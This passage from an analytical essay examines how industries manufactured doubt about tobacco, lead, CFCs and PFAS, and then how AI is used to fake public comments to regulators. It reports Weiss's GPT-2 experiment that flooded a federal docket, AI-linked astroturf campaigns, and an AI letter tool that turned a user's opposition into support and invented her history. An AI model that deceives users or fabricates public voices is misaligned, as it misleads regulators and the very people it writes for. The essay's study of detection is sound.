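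Publicity took a lot of skilled labour. When the chemical industry hired Hill and Knowlton to defend dioxin, a toxic by-product of manufacturing, the firm trained scientists as spokespeople and arranged more than 400 media interviews in five months. Astroturfing also needed many people, but they did not have to be experts. In the 1990s, businesses in Washington state and Maryland opposed limits on smoking at work, which both states adopted anyway. The tobacco industry supported much of that opposition, but the public comments did not disclose it.

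Intimidation requires a target with something to lose. R.J. Reynolds went to court for the records of a researcher who had studied how children reacted to its cartoon mascot, Joe Camel, and obtained laboratory notebooks and participants' personal information. Another tactic, gaining access to officials, requires holding one of a small number of seats. Two employees of the Lead Industries Association sat on an American National Standards Institute committee on toxic dusts, where they campaigned for weaker limits on lead in workplace air.

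The limiting inputs in the table are inferred from what companies paid for and worried about. A dash means the cost is unclear, often because it would have been part of a larger legal or publicity budget.

| Tactic | Example | Limiting input | Recorded cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding research | Center for Indoor Air Research | Reputable scientists willing to take the money | $15.2 million, 1989–93 |
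| Attacking studies | Reanalysis of the beryllium data | Experts' time, access to raw data | – |
| Ghostwriting | Tobacco lawyers' hidden management of the study of Japanese couples | A credible named author, secrecy | – |
| Front groups | The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition | Spokespeople with no visible tie to the sponsor, secrecy | Not known for the coalition; ExxonMobil gave 43 think tanks and similar groups nearly $16 million, 1998–2005 |
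| Astroturfing | Business opposition to smoking limits in Washington and Maryland | People willing to write or sign, staff to organise them | – |
| Intimidation | Threat to sue Randolph Byers over lead | Lawyers, a hold over the target's work or income | – |
| Shaping standards of proof | Philip Morris's proposal to disregard any risk below a doubling | Allies in other industries, access to lawmakers, years of work | – |
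| Direct access to officials | Lead industry employees on the standards committee | Seats on committees, officials' time | – |

Hiring more people could make a hidden campaign bigger, but it also made exposure more likely, because anyone who helped could later talk. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each insider has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking in any year, independently of the others. Ten insiders would have about a 67% chance of keeping a secret for 40 years, while a hundred would have about a 2% chance.

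### Is there one playbook?

The historian Naomi Oreskes writes in Scientific American that tobacco companies developed a "playbook" and that the same arguments later delayed action on acid rain and the ozone hole. The Union of Concerned Scientists also publishes a "Disinformation Playbook", but says that most companies don't use such tactics.

Snowdon (2025) calls the corporate playbook a self-serving myth. He works for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London that has received tobacco money. He argues that lobbying, building coalitions, talking to the media and threatening legal action are standard in every sector, and that health charities do these things too. He is right that a list of such tactics is weak evidence that a company is behaving badly. But his defence doesn't cover suppressing a study or hiding who managed it, and the case against the tobacco companies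 relied heavily on that sort of conduct.

A bigger weakness is how researchers chose their cases. UCSF's *Corporate Strategies*, a project description, explains that the university's researchers wanted to know whether tobacco differed from other industries. They compared it with lead, vinyl chloride and silicosis, all already notorious hazards. Legg and colleagues searched for texts about corporate influence, and 27 of their 68 texts came from experts on that subject. They also looked for texts that would fill gaps in their classification. This is a sensible way to collect tactics, but it cannot show how common each one is. Nobody drew industries at random or set out to include companies that accepted early evidence of harm and changed their product.

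Legg and colleagues also acknowledge that they found more strategies in industries where lawsuits had opened company files, so the count of 10 strategies for gambling may be low only because fewer people have read casinos' memos.

The campaigns resemble each other partly because they shared advisers. Hill and Knowlton worked for both tobacco and chemical companies, and the consultants who reanalysed the beryllium data had worked extensively for tobacco. The Center for Public Integrity examined 149 articles and letters by leading scientists at Gradient, a consulting firm with clients in many industries. In 98% of them, the scientists found the substance in question harmless at the levels people usually encounter. That figure is suspiciously high, although companies may mostly hire such a firm when they expect the evidence to support them.

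But advisers cannot explain all of it, because some of the tactics are older than the tobacco campaign. Ethyl had the right to approve drafts of government research in the 1920s. In the 1930s the silica industry funded a scientific journal, which agreed in return to publish the industry's own abstracts. Companies with a dangerous product and similar regulators can evidently develop the same tactics independently. "Playbook" is a fair word for tactics that many companies used, some of them borrowed, but it is misleading if it suggests that the companies all followed one plan.

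Companies were also sometimes right that evidence was weak, as when the EPA corrected its report on secondhand smoke in response to the industry's criticisms. A modest flaw in a study can produce an apparent 16% or 20% increase in risk, so asking for more than one study is reasonable. Companies also have legitimate reasons to fund research. Schachtman Law, a legal blog that defends industry on this point, notes that they often have a legal duty to test their products.

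One way to judge critics is to check whether they keep the same standard when the evidence changes. Legg and colleagues quote two researchers who accuse companies of demanding animal studies when a chemical causes cancer in people, and human studies when it causes cancer in animals. Neither kind of evidence would satisfy a company that did this. Health advocates should have to pass the same test. Bero reports that when California assessed secondhand smoke, supporters and critics judged the science by different criteria, apparently to suit positions they already held.

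## Under what conditions were campaigns defeated?

Companies defended cigarettes, leaded petrol, lead paint and fossil fuels with much the same tactics but very different results. Here, a campaign counts as defeated if sales or public policy turned decisively against the product. By that standard, the leaded petrol campaign was defeated completely and the tobacco campaign was defeated slowly. The paint companies lost their product but delayed paying for the damage for decades, and the fossil-fuel campaign has not been defeated yet.

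### Six conditions compared

Six conditions could explain why some campaigns were defeated and others weren't. Independent measurement gives officials data that the industry neither paid for nor controlled. Internal documents show what a company knew. Financial liability can make a campaign cost more than it saves. A rival industry that gains from regulation brings its own money and lobbyists, and an affordable substitute makes regulation cheaper for everyone else. Finally, a company gains less by manufacturing doubt when the regulator is allowed to act on incomplete proof.

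| Condition | Tobacco | Leaded petrol | Lead paint (US) | Fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent measurement | Early 1950s | 1965 | By 1925 | By 1990 |
| Internal documents public | 1994 leak, 1998 settlement | Mostly after sales ended | Mostly after the 1978 ban | 1998 leak, 2015 memos |
| Financial liability | 1997–98 | None comparable | 2019 | None so far |
| Rival industry that gained | No | Carmakers, from 1970 | Unclear | Solar and battery makers, from the 2010s, but much smaller |
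| Affordable substitute | Quitting, though addiction makes it hard | Alcohol blends, by 1921 | Yes, since other countries restricted lead paint by the 1930s | Partly, from the 2010s |
| Regulator able to act on incomplete proof | No federal agency until 2009 | 1970 law, 1976 ruling | 1970s | 2009–2026, now in court |
| Outcome | Smoking fell from about 45% of US adults to 11% | Off US roads by 1996 | Banned in homes, but old paint remains | Still about four-fifths of the world's energy |

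The campaign for leaded petrol lost without a damaging leak or a large settlement, so neither was necessary for defeat. Tobacco lost without a rival industry, so that was not necessary either. Evidence of harm was not enough to defeat a campaign. American doctors had plenty of evidence by 1925 that lead paint poisoned children, but companies sold it for another fifty years.

Having a substitute was not enough to defeat a campaign either. Needleman and Gee recount that US military tests in 1933 found petrol with 20% alcohol almost exactly as powerful as leaded petrol, but nobody published the report. Ethyl would not let dealers wholesale its lead additive if they used alcohol in other fuels. In 1940 the courts ordered it to supply anyone who met minimum technical standards, but by then one alcohol blend, Agrol, had failed. Agrol had sold at 2,000 service stations, but it cost the trade an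 extra penny to handle, and its plant closed in 1939.

Decades later, Needleman asked a DuPont representative over dinner why the company's chemists had never developed a safer additive. The man replied that DuPont would not spend $100 million on the research because its economists expected petrol sales to level off. This is Needleman's account, and both men had been drinking, but it is consistent with how DuPont behaved over another chemical, for which its economists eventually decided that developing an alternative was worth the money.

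### Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light.

DuPont, the largest producer, responded much as Ethyl had in 1925. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts that the company promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, and asked the government to wait two or three years for the results. American consumers and lawmakers turned against CFC spray cans anyway, and the US banned most of them by 1978. When EPA proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped organise a trade association against them. The proposal stalled, official estimates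 of ozone loss fell, and around 1981 DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs in September 1986, and a year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere. DuPont then announced that it would phase out CFCs. Its chairman had said only three weeks earlier that production would continue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. In 1990 governments agreed to a full phase-out. The treaty has halted 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

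DuPont said it had simply followed the science, and its sudden reversal in 1988 gives that claim some support. Maxwell and Briscoe think money mattered at least as much. The spray-can ban had left American factories with too much capacity, and the real price of CFCs had not risen for over a decade. Companies expected to sell substitutes for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and only a few large firms could make them. But customers would not buy a more expensive chemical while CFCs were legal, so DuPont needed regulation to create the market. Maxwell and Briscoe also think the ozone hole and the threat of stricter American rules influenced the company. Their account relies partly on help from DuPont officials, who may remember events in the company's favor.

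The economist Geoffrey Heal and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein go further, arguing that substitutes were already available or that the industry had made a breakthrough before the treaty. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, believed instead that the treaty had set off the research. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) tested these claims by counting US patents that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes. It compared them with patents on air pollutants that had similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. After 1987, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% relative to the comparison group. A second statistical method put the increase at about 135%, so its size is uncertain.

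The timing of the patents is more revealing. The number of patents climbed gradually after governments signed, whereas companies that had been hiding finished inventions should have rushed to patent them immediately. DuPont officials also said in 1988 that replacements for key uses, mainly refrigeration, were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

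Patents don't show what companies expect to invent, though. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, reports that DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s. It restarted the work in 1986, before the treaty, and spent over $45 million in 1989 alone. DuPont had no finished replacement when it changed sides, but it had good reason to expect to develop one before its competitors. That helps explain why it could accept a treaty. It doesn't explain the timing, because DuPont already knew of several possible replacements when it gave up on them in 1981. By 1986, the ozone hole had been discovered and new rules had become more likely.

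CFC producers stopped opposing regulation without a leak of their files or a large damages award. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still arguing about what caused the ozone hole. No outside rival had to beat DuPont, because the company expected to profit from replacing its own product.

### PFAS

Internal company files on the long-lasting chemicals called PFAS came out before most of the independent science. DuPont was again one of the main companies, and in 1961 its chief toxicologist found that related materials enlarged rats' livers and advised handling them "with extreme care". By 1981 the company knew that two of eight babies born to exposed workers had birth defects. Gaber and colleagues found that DuPont moved women away from the chemical, presented this as a precaution, and told staff it knew of no evidence that the chemical caused birth defects.

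Outsiders could not easily check how PFOA, one of the main PFAS chemicals, moved through the body, because until at least 1990 no supplier sold the radioactively labelled version that scientists could have used to trace it. The secrecy began to break down in 1998, when a landowner named Tennant sued DuPont over waste on his property and his lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained company files through discovery.

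| What followed | Date | Years after Tennant sued |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont settles with Tennant | 2001 | 3 |
| US phase-out of PFOS, a related chemical | 2002 | 4 |
| DuPont agrees to pay $16.5 million over its failure to report risks to EPA | 2005 | 7 |
| Science panel links PFOA to kidney and testicular cancer | 2011 | 13 |
| US manufacturers finish eliminating PFOA | 2015 | 17 |
| Injury claims by more than 3,500 people reach $670.7 million | 2017 | 19 |
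| EPA sets enforceable national limits for drinking water | 2024 | 26 |

DuPont's 2005 payment was less than 2% of the $1 billion a year it earned from PFOA, so it can hardly have hurt the company. A second lawsuit mattered more, because its settlement made DuPont pay for the science panel. Exposing the campaign thus helped to create independent measurement. Gaber and colleagues describe the companies' strategy as producing silence more than manufacturing doubt. Their archive was small, though, and *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* cites other industry files that describe a plan to "command the science".

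Internal company documents are more valuable when nobody outside the company has done the research, because they may hold the best early evidence of harm. If companies are instead disputing published research, as the tobacco companies did, their documents mostly add evidence of bad faith.

The American limits are still not secure. In May 2026, EPA proposed giving water suppliers until 2031 to meet the limits on PFOA and PFOS, and dropping the limits on three other PFAS chemicals and certain mixtures (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *PFAS in Drinking Water*). Neither proposal was final by 21 November (Jones 2026, *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*). Industry also lost in court in August, when judges rejected waste companies' challenge to EPA's listing of PFOA and PFOS as hazardous substances (Quinn 2026, *Judges reject waste sector challenge to EPA's PFAS hazardous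 designation*).

### Did exposure follow defeat?

Exposure may have followed defeat more often than it caused it. The Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences both concluded in 1986 that secondhand smoke causes disease, and EPA agreed in 1992. The first big leak of tobacco industry documents came in 1994, when smoking had already been falling for decades. *Combining Social Science and Environmental Health Research for Community Engagement* describes how the historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner obtained huge volumes of lead industry papers by working on lawsuits. Here too exposure came late, as they published their history in 2002, years after American cars had stopped using leaded petrol.

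The legal system makes this order likely. A plaintiff usually needs good evidence of harm before suing a rich company, and discovery begins only after the suit is filed. So documents would tend to surface late even if they had a large effect once public.

PFAS is the clearest exception, since the lawsuits came first and led to much of the science. Tobacco is a partial exception. The leaked files cannot explain why people gave up smoking in the 1970s, but they reached the states before the settlements and probably improved the terms. They also helped the government prove fraud. Exposure seems to have had more effect on who paid than on whether people kept using the product. For the oil companies, it has so far affected neither. The *New York Times* published their 1998 plan within weeks, and the campaign continued.

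### What six cases can support

Independent measurement is the strongest candidate for a necessary condition. It came before the decisive losses in tobacco, leaded petrol, lead paint, CFCs and PFAS. In the case of leaded petrol, nobody could show that Kehoe was wrong until Patterson measured lead for himself. An agency, a legislature, a court or a group of governments also had to have the power to impose a decision. Tobacco lost ground to several of these before any federal agency had broad authority over it.

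Substitutes and rival industries probably made defeat faster and more complete. The two products that disappeared most thoroughly, leaded petrol and CFCs, were also the two whose removal suited a very large company. Maxwell and Briscoe predicted in 1997 that climate policy would be harder, because the costs of acting would fall on a few industries while the benefits would be spread widely. Their prediction has held up well, and it is better evidence than a pattern noticed afterwards. Defeat did not require internal documents or liability, although they made companies pay and, for PFAS, revealed the danger.

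Six cases cannot support much more than this. Six conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, so at least 58 combinations are missing from the evidence. The conditions also cause one another, as when a PFAS lawsuit paid for research. One clear counterexample is enough to show that a condition was not necessary, but a seventh case could disprove the claim that independent measurement was always necessary. The selection problem in the archives applies here too, since all six cases are notorious.

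The list may also leave out an important condition, defection. Perhaps a campaign is most vulnerable when one of its members sees more profit in leaving. Liggett broke with the other cigarette companies, General Motors turned against the lead additive it had helped to create, and DuPont abandoned the other CFC producers.

Luck also mattered. Nigel Haigh, writing in Needleman and Gee's chapter, describes how Europe came to require unleaded petrol in 1985. Britain wanted it to protect children's health, after a well-funded public campaign and shortly before an election, while Germany wanted to protect its forests. Haigh calls it "pure chance" that the two concerns arose together, and doubts that the law would have passed so quickly otherwise.

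### What each condition presupposes

Independent measurement requires money, materials and access, which a government can withhold. In September 2026, PBS News' *Trump administration stalled a survey of PFAS in wastewater* reported such a case, citing two former EPA officials. The survey would have helped regulators identify which industries were releasing the chemicals. Measurement also needs an audience that trusts somebody to judge the results. Luther Terry earned some of that trust in the 1960s by letting the Tobacco Institute strike names from his list of experts. A similar gesture probably wouldn't satisfy everyone about climate change in the United States, where people's views now follow their party.

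Exposing a campaign depends on people writing things down and keeping them. Large companies have to keep records because hundreds of employees cannot coordinate for decades from memory. Some of DuPont's PFAS files survive even though executives wanted one of the memos destroyed. In 1986 a Brown and Williamson lawyer, quoted by Bero, advised that the company's parent should "cease producing information" abroad that could help plaintiffs. A handful of people using AI agents might need far fewer memos to coordinate.

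Liability works only against a defendant that courts can identify, that still exists when the case ends, and that has money. California's lead-paint case took 19 years, and the tobacco companies agreed to pay the states over a period of 25 years. Front groups make poor defendants. The Global Climate Coalition, for example, closed in 2002, so anyone seeking damages for what it told the public has to pursue the oil companies that belonged to it. The racketeering case against the tobacco companies also depended on the defendants having worked together for decades.

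Regulation, rivals and substitutes all depend on there being a product. The EPA could order refiners to remove lead because it knew who they were, and fewer than half a dozen major companies dominated CFC production. An influence operation aimed at a single election may have no product to ban and no competitor who would profit from replacing it.

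## Can AI manufacture public support in front of regulators?

Astroturfing used to need people willing to write or sign letters, and staff to organise them. AI can now do much of that work, so letters to regulators are an obvious place to look for its effects. But campaigners could already send millions of fake comments in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and some recent campaigns that critics call AI-driven may have used very little AI.

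### The net-neutrality comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging companies for faster delivery. The proposal drew more than 22 million comments, a record. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press, 2021).

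| Who sent the fake comments | Number | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Firms working for Broadband for America, an industry group | over 8.5 million | Repeal the rules |
| A 19-year-old in California | over 7.7 million | Keep the rules |
| Unidentified senders, many giving foreign addresses | over 1.6 million | Keep the rules |

Broadband for America's members include AT&T and Comcast. Internal documents from its campaign describe the aim as a show of "widespread grassroots support" that would give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The campaign hired lead generators, firms that collect the contact details of possible customers, to attract real supporters with gift cards and prize draws. Nearly all of the firms instead "simply fabricated consumers' responses", according to the attorney general's report, which Common Dreams (2021) quotes. They copied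 names and addresses they already had, and one firm used details that had been stolen and posted online.

The industry group spent $4.2 million on its 8.5 million comments:

$4,200,000 ÷ 8,500,000 ≈ $0.49 per comment

Very little of that 49 cents can have paid for writing. Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes a template from one of the campaigns in which a sentence had eight parts, each with three interchangeable phrases. That gives 3⁸ = 6,561 versions. The money was meant to buy the agreement of real people, so signatures were the limiting input before language models existed. The lead generators got around that limit by fabricating the agreement.

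A language model would have improved the comments without making them much cheaper to write. At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process), a 300-token comment costs $0.0006, so 8.5 million different comments would cost about $5,100. Their varied wording would have made the fakes harder to detect. Only about 6% of the comments in the docket were unique, according to *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), and analysts found many of the fakes by looking for repeated wording. Better writing would not have hidden other clues. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments arrived in the same second, and about a third of all comments came from temporary or disposable email domains.

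People who judged the comments by wording alone were also misled about who was responsible. Weiss, relying on earlier analyses, wrote that about 17 million of the comments supported repeal, which cannot be right if more than 9 million fake comments opposed it. The attorney general's office, by contrast, had internal documents to work from.

Three of the lead generators, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed in 2021 to pay $4.4 million, or about 83 cents for each of the more than 5.3 million fake comments they had produced. Two of them had used the same methods on other agencies and on legislators, according to Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments* (2021). Three more firms paid $615,000 in 2023, according to Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023). Together, the penalties were more than the campaign had cost, but Broadband for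 America paid none of them. The attorney general concluded that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs and hidden the industry's role, but found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud".

The FCC voted 3–2 for repeal in December 2017. Its majority had proposed the repeal before any comments came in, so the campaign probably changed few minds inside the commission but gave the decision the appearance of public support, as intended.

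### Two early experiments

Weiss tested whether a language model could write public comments that nobody would recognise as fake. In October 2019 he trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards, further on real public comments. He then wrote a program that submitted its output to a federal website collecting views on a change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes. Over four days the program submitted 1,001 comments, which made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments received. The website blocked none of them. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew them.

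He also showed some of the comments to 108 people recruited online, after training them on more obvious fakes. They classified the machine-written comments correctly 49.63% of the time, about the same as guessing. Officials who read comments for a living might have done better. But the model had only 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training, and far more capable models are now available to anyone. An agency can't rely on its staff to spot machine-written comments by reading them.

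In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran a similar test on politicians, emailing more than 7,000 American state legislators letters on six issues. People wrote some of the letters, and GPT-3, the successor to Weiss's model, wrote the others. Legislators were about 2 percentage points less likely to answer the GPT-3 letters. Replies are weak evidence of influence, since an office may answer every letter and ignore them all, but they suggest that staff thought most of the letters were real.

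### The gas-appliance vote in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 its staff proposed two rules to move the region from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. Heat pumps would have made up 30% of manufacturers' heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036. Customers could still have bought gas appliances, but manufacturers would have paid a fee of $50 to $500 on each one they sold. The agency estimated that the rules would eventually cut emissions of smog-forming nitrogen oxides by six tons a day and prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

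The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5 on 6 June 2025. Before the vote, it had received more than 20,000 emails opposing them, while most items it considers attract fewer than ten comments. The *Los Angeles Times* later used public records to trace the campaign to CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The investigation, republished by GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, found that Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had taken credit for the campaign in a sponsored article. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the firm had contacted more than half a million people from its database.

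Agency staff became suspicious. One email thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule his own staff had written. Several messages that appeared to be from different people came from a single CiviClick address. *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* (Takemura) reports that staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent the letters and three said they knew nothing about them.

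Three denials show that something went wrong, but not how often. Even if the five people were a random sample, the true share who had not written could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They weren't, because people who discover that somebody has used their name may be more likely to reply than people with nothing to report. The agency said it could draw no definite conclusion.

It is also unclear how, or whether, the campaign used AI. CiviClick sells software that helps customers personalise letters, and the first reports implied that Klink had used it. Clevinger has since denied that the firm used AI for this campaign. Critics doubt the denial, but nobody has published conclusive evidence. Klink did not answer questions about who paid for the emails. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent of the Southern California Gas Company (SoCalGas). That connection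 is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that either company paid.

The board faced pressure from several other directions. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) describes a coordinated campaign by SoCalGas and others that wrongly called the rules a "ban". SoCalGas told Floodlight, for *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California’s boldest clean-air plan in decades*, that its outreach was a regular part of any rulemaking. Klink said that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had opposed the rules. The region's federal prosecutor had warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and a court had already struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. About 250 people joined the final meeting, and many of the opponents worried about the cost of new wiring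 and equipment.

People inside the agency told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but consultants have the same incentive to exaggerate their influence as the publicists whose memos are in the tobacco archives. One changed vote would only have produced a 6–6 tie. The emails may have mattered, but no one can separate their effect from that of forty city halls and a threatened lawsuit.

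### Similar campaigns elsewhere

Around the same time, regulators in the San Francisco Bay Area received emails opposing their air-quality rules. The Common Sense Coalition, organised by the business-backed Bay Area Council, had sent them through Speak4, another platform that advertises AI. The *San Francisco Chronicle* confirmed that at least ten were sent in people's names without their consent, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*. One of those people, Anthony Clewis, said the letter in his name was forged.

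*Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the software firm sent at least 85 letters. It also reports that Chevron, which owns a refinery in the area, gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. At the time, the council was campaigning against a rule that would phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. That spring, the regulator's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year. But the *Chronicle* had exposed the emails by March, before the quarter in which Chevron paid, and neither Chevron nor the council has explained what the money was for. The payment is therefore better evidence of Chevron's interest in the council's work than of who paid for the emails.

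Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, apparently from constituents, and learned that those constituents hadn't sent them. Takemura reports that CiviClick had helped produce those emails too. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes officials in Ohio and other states receiving large numbers of seemingly fabricated comments that attack renewable energy and promote fossil fuels, and says Ohio's regulators have done little about it. The net-neutrality case showed that comments can be faked without AI.

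The clearest evidence of AI changing what people say comes from a campaign supporting Paramount's $111 billion purchase of Warner Bros. A group called Neighbors for Strong Communities wanted California's attorney general to drop a lawsuit against the deal, and its website offered an AI tool to help visitors write to him. When Rachel Antell, an archival producer, entered a letter opposing the merger, the tool turned it into a letter of support and made up a personal history for her, according to Techdirt's *Fake Consumer Group Using AI To Generate Fake Support For Paramount Merger* (2026). The group doesn't disclose its donors and denies that Paramount funds it directly.

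Antell noticed the change, but someone in a hurry might have missed it and sent the letter. The letter would then have come from a real person at a real address who had in some sense consented to it. If the attorney general's office had phoned to check, the sender would have truthfully confirmed writing in.

### How common is AI in public comments?

AI seems to be rare in the kind of technical proceeding that mostly attracts companies and trade groups. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* ran 144 comments from two FCC proceedings through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram classified 131 of them (91%) as entirely human and only two as entirely AI-generated. The institute acknowledges that such programs make mistakes and that campaigners are more likely to use AI where they want to simulate mass support. (An AI model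 wrote the post from the institute's data, as the post cheerfully admits.)

A large number of comments isn't good evidence of AI either. In 2026 news organisations reported that 500,000 people had commented on a White House proposal to change the rules for federal grants, although the government had posted only about 50,000 comments. *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (presentofcoding, 2026) explains the likely reason. Anyone who attached a file to a comment on regulations.gov, the main federal comment website, could state how many people it represented, and the site added that number to its public total. To show this, the bloggers filed one comment on an unrelated notice about public land and claimed to represent 999,999 people, and the total rose overnight from 310 to more than a million.

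*How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) reports that the government has since closed that loophole. It also counts the comments that agencies published, which rose from a yearly average of about 279,000 in 2008–2015 to 1.52 million in 2016–2025. A few heavily publicised proposals attract a large share of these comments. Most of the second period came before language models were in wide use, so AI didn't start the rise, though it may be adding to it now.

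### Why numbers matter when the law says they shouldn't

The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, reminded them in the Federal Register (2021) that they have to answer the significant points in comments rather than count comments. This helps explain why *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* concluded that fake and automated comments were not a crisis for federal rulemaking. That conclusion was based partly on interviews with agency staff in 2020, before capable language models were widely available.

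Elected officials have good reason to count the letters they receive. The South Coast board includes city councillors and other local politicians, who want to know what voters think and may lose their seats if they misjudge it. They also have few other measures of opinion on something as obscure as a water-heater rule. If an item normally attracts five letters, a few hundred can look like widespread opposition. A campaign with a limited budget will therefore probably have more influence on a local board than on a federal agency, and most of the recent cases involve local or state officials.

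Federal agencies are more easily swayed by good arguments than by large numbers of comments. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 42.3 million comments on federal rules from 2016 to 2026, using language models to match comments with the parts of each rule that changed. Agencies took wording directly from 11% of comments on provisions they modified and 26% of comments on provisions they newly added. These figures are approximate, because human checkers agreed with only 80% of a sample of the models' judgements, and an agency may sometimes have arrived at the same words for its own reasons. Still, a well-drafted comment seems to have a decent chance of getting its wording into the final rule.

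Language models are not yet very good at writing expert comments unaided. When Spangher and colleagues asked models to criticise proposed rules, only 18% to 30% of the feedback matched points that real commenters had made. The feedback tended to be general, with few citations and none of the experience that a nurse or a mine inspector would bring. But a company could give a model its own data, its engineers' objections and its lawyers' theories, and have it write hundreds of distinct technical submissions from different trade bodies. The agency would have to read and answer the significant ones. When Philip Morris set out to delay the EPA's assessment of secondhand smoke, people had to write the industry's comments. None of the recent cases worked this way, but mass-produced objections that sound expert could cause federal agencies more trouble than mass-produced letters from invented citizens.

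### What officials can do

Officials could start by asking people whether they wrote the letters. South Coast's check was sensible but too small. At the same response rate, the agency would have had to contact about 3,400 people to hear from 100. If 60 of those 100 denied writing, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, and the people who didn't reply could still differ from those who did. Telephone calls might work better than emails, and the check has to finish before the vote.

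Agencies can verify senders as comments arrive. Nastri told his board that South Coast was considering a secure comment portal, and Weiss recommended CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated programs. AI agents can increasingly solve these puzzles. A confirmation code sent to a phone or postal address would be harder to defeat, but each extra step puts off some genuine commenters, particularly those with poor internet access or a reason to stay anonymous, such as an employee criticising an employer. A reader of the presentofcoding post suggested a lighter measure, letting only registered organisations submit comments in bulk and requiring them to give a tax number.

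Federal agencies can protect themselves better by treating a thousand versions of one argument as one argument. Software that looks for repeated wording will miss versions that a language model has rephrased, but a language model can also group comments by what they claim. At least seven federal agencies already report using AI to help analyse comments. One participant in a discussion described in GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Summary* proposed keeping this sorting separate from judging the comments' merits, which people would still do. Agencies also need to check the sorting for bias. Most of the models that Spangher and colleagues tested agreed most with government and industry commenters, and they agreed with as little as 26% of labour unions' claims. The study tested how models write comments, not how they sort them, but a model with the same leanings could leave a union's best point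 out of its summary.

Screening out everything that AI helped to write would be a mistake. The Technology Policy Institute examined one FCC filing by a satellite company, Embratel TVSAT. People had apparently written the sections on the company's own circumstances, while Pangram detected AI in many of the more routine ones. Using AI this way isn't dishonest. AI can also help people with disabilities and others who would struggle to write a formal comment. A filter for AI text would block their comments but not a human-written template submitted under a stolen name.

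Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1159, California's law on AI-generated public comments, on 30 September 2026. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the law as "making clear" that comments at local meetings must come from real people. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), an AI system is not a "person" entitled to comment or request records. The law forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person has contacted an agency. People may still use AI for their own comments if they send roughly as many as an ordinary person would.

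Two civil-liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed an earlier version because they thought it put up barriers to participation without doing much about fraud. Legislators then added the protection for people's own use and the ban on impersonation, which partly answers that objection. The ban still covers only impersonation that uses AI, so it wouldn't have applied to the lead generators of 2017, and it wouldn't apply to CiviClick's emails if Clevinger is telling the truth. The law also lets agencies use the detection tools that AI companies must provide under an earlier act. But that act requires tools for audio, images and video, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), and most public comments are text.

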